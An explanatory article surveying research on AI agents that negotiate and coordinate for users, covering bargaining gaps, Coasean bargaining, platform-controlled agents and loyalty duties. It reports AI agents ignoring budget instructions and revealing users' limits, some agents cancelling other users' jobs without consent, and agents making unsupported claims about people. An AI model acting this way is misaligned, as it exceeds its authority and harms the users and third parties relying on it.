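Weaker models also ignored their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Some agents paid more than the retail price. This often happened when the seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend and the buyer's agent told it. The seller's agent then used that figure as its starting point, whereas pricing software has to estimate what a customer would pay.

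The models in this simulation are now old, and today's are probably much better at keeping to a budget. But a gap can persist even as every model improves, because the outcome depends on how the two sides compare. When six Qwen models of different sizes negotiated with one another, the larger ones got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who rely on small models on their own devices while merchants use large ones in the cloud.

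### Help for people who can't afford experts

Many people now have no agent to bargain for them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could help where one side has far more experience than the other. A family may buy a home once a decade from people who sell homes every week. An agent could draw on millions of earlier sales and read every document without getting tired. It could also stop firms from profiting from customers' predictable mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call. The paper is by five economists, one of whom works for Amazon.

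Agents could also make people harder to wear down. In bargaining theory, the side that can wait longer tends to get better terms, and having an agent wait costs only some computing power. Suppose a company owes a customer $40, and recovering it would take three hours on the phone. Someone who values an hour at $20 will give up, so the company can safely ignore the claim. If an agent can pursue it for 50 cents, the company has to expect most customers to persist.

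*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) predicts that agents will shift power from platforms to users. An agent could challenge unfair charges, cancel subscriptions and carry a user's preferences from one service to another, but only if sites give it access, which Amazon is resisting. Agents could also find people with the same grievance and help them complain or leave together. This might let the classmates in the earlier example leave an app they stay on only because everyone else does. Each agent could promise that its user will leave if ten others make the same promise, which would be enough departures to start the rest leaving.

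Companies will have agents too, and an agent handling refunds will be able to negotiate for as long as a customer's agent can. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond by making their prices harder to compare. Agents can also cause problems when many people use them. If tailoring a job application takes no effort, employers receive far more applications, and a careful cover letter no longer shows that the applicant really wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

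### Ten thousand residents and one factory

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier hopes that AI agents could replace much of today's regulation. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. Bargaining is usually hard because thousands of people would have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier thinks personal agents could bring those people into a coalition almost instantly.

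Suppose a factory could gain $1 million by increasing its emissions, which would cost each of 10,000 residents $150. Together the residents would lose $1.5 million, so they would be better off paying the factory slightly more than $100 each to drop the plan. They wouldn't bother if organising this took each of them a day they valued at $200, but they would if their AI agents could do it for a dollar each.

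The residents have to pay only if the factory has a right to pollute. If they have a right to clean air instead, the factory must offer them at least $1.5 million for permission to pollute, which is more than it would gain, so it doesn't pollute. Emissions are the same under both rules, but the residents pay over $1 million under the first and nothing under the second. Under the first rule, a neighbourhood where people can't spare $100 gets the pollution. Krier accepts that agents can't decide who starts out with which rights, and leaves this to democratic politics. People's leverage in these bargains would therefore depend on how those rights are assigned.

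Easy communication also doesn't stop people from leaving others to pay. An agent seeking the best deal for its user should withhold the $100 and rely on the other 9,999 residents to pay, and every other agent has the same incentive.

A related problem arises when one homeowner demands an absurd price to let a building project go ahead. Krier proposes that the homeowners each privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turn the answers into a single offer with the same payment for everyone. Krier argues that owners would then do best to answer honestly, since exaggerating only risks losing the deal, but an owner could sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose all three owners on a street must agree and would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. The highest figure sets the payment, so the third owner could gain by claiming $40,000 if the developer seemed likely to pay it. Krier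 would also charge people who keep naming inflated prices, which would make exaggerating less attractive.

In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) similarly envisions agents as people's "faithful representatives" that negotiate cheaply for them.

### Whose agent is it?

All of this requires agents that work for their users. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that by default most agents will work for platforms instead. Platforms have the customers, data and money to build them, and could design them to favour their own products or those of advertisers. After a few years, such an agent would hold so much information about its user that switching to another would mean much worse service. Shahidi and colleagues call agents provided by platforms "bowling-shoe" agents, because customers use them the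 way they use a bowling alley's shoes, instead of bringing their own.

Krier thinks competition will prevent this, because if switching is easy, users will quickly spot and abandon an agent that exploits them. Project Deal casts doubt on this, since its participants could compare the results and still didn't clearly favour the better agent. Independent tests might help. Anthropic found the gap by having both models trade the same goods, and a consumer organisation could test agents on the market in the same way. Consumer Reports plans to test benchmarks for whether agents are loyal to their users.

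Kapoor and colleagues want agents to run on open models, either on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so that a company couldn't quietly change whose interests the agents serve. But an agent small enough to run on a phone might bargain less well than a merchant's larger one. People would then have to choose between an agent they can trust and one that bargains well. Kapoor and colleagues recognise that good agents may be too demanding for personal devices for some time, and call for affordable computing power and publicly funded models.

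### When everyone brings their own agent

Loyal agents can still produce a bad result for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person on a team a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everybody. The study tested up to five recent models in four simulated settings where people's requests competed for a limited resource. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of these settings, with team members able to message one another.

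| What people shared | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with urgent patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

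In the remaining setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Many agents in large teams did nothing. When agents shared a computing budget, 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action in groups of four, compared with 10 percent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, though Claude Opus 5 never did. When arranging meals and trips, agents sometimes checked out before seeing a message with another user's request. Both Claude models made unsupported claims about someone in more than half of these runs, according to an AI judge whose ratings the researchers did not check against human ratings.

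*Worse Together* shows that giving everyone a capable agent and a way to talk isn't enough to produce good agreements. It doesn't directly test Krier's proposal, which relies on prices and enforceable contracts that its settings mostly lacked. It also scores the group's result, and some people may do better with their own agent even when the group does worse.

Simple rules fixed much of the problem. In the clinic, instructions such as not to turn urgent patients away raised Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. In the group bookings, the researchers reran Opus 5's failed attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73 percent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46 percent without it.

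But someone has to impose these rules. If a platform does it, the platform can also decide whose request to set aside, and users lose some of the leverage their own agents gave them. Paliskara and colleagues point out that in many shared settings, no one will be in a position to appoint a lead agent.

Agents may also coordinate badly because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents eight jobs to complete. With one model, the groups completed six on average when all nine agents had the same information, and 7.25 when each also received a different number. Giving all nine the same number made things worse, so the improvement came from the difference between agents. If millions of people used agents built on the same few models, those agents might all pursue the same cheap flat and overlook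 another.

### A basic agent for everyone

Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide a basic agent to people who can't pay for one, much as poor defendants get a public defender. People could also receive vouchers for agents or computing power. Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

Agents will be like phones in this respect only if spending more on them soon stops improving the result. Shahidi and colleagues doubt that better agents will bring ever larger gains. But if more computing power still improves an agent's performance, the price of agents could rise with the stakes. A landlord could then spend more on an agent for an important lease than a tenant's voucher would cover. Like the Haiku users, the tenant would have a competent agent but get a worse price.

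Another safeguard would match agents of similar ability. In Project Deal's table, the price is almost the same whether both sides use Haiku or both use Opus. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that describe what an agent can do, so that people could tell their own agents to deal only with equally capable ones. Two neighbours trading a bicycle could easily do this, but if every large landlord in town used a stronger agent, a tenant who insisted on an equal match could not rent from any of them.

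Pattison and colleagues concede that inequality between agents won't be easy to fix, but question whether it would be worse than the inequality that already exists. A tenant with a weak agent might still do better than one who faces the landlord's lawyer alone. Neither Project Deal nor the simulation by Zhu and colleagues can settle this, because neither included people who bargained for themselves.

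### What a loyal agent would owe its user

People who act for others, such as lawyers, often owe them a legal duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that under this duty, the benefits of an agent's actions should go to the person it represents. The hidden instructions companies give their AI systems can conflict with this principle. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that no such duty currently applies to conversational AI. If it did, a company could hardly tell its chatbot to secretly talk people into buying a sponsor's book.

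US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). His office's (2026) summary of the earlier draft lists a duty of loyalty to the user and limits on making money from users' data. The draft would also require platforms with more than 50 million US users a month to give people's chosen agents access, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*.

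Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion in which participants debated whether a loyal agent must actively advance its user's interests or merely avoid harming the user. An agent that paid $60 for a lamp on sale elsewhere for $50 might meet the weaker standard but would fail the stricter one. The stricter standard could make situations shared by several users harder to manage, because an agent that must put its own user first has less reason to give way to others.

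*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns an agent's duties into tests that software can run on the record of a negotiation. The agent must never accept terms worse than its user's limit, exceed its authority, reveal the user's secrets or make false claims, and it must keep trying if an institution stonewalls. The agents that overspent or revealed their budgets in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues would fail. Haiku might well have passed, since selling the ruby for $35 would have broken none of these rules if the owner had set a minimum of $30. The benchmark scores the quality of a deal separately from the agent's loyalty, so a law that required only loyalty would allow such a sale, even though the owner would get $30 less than the $65 Opus got.
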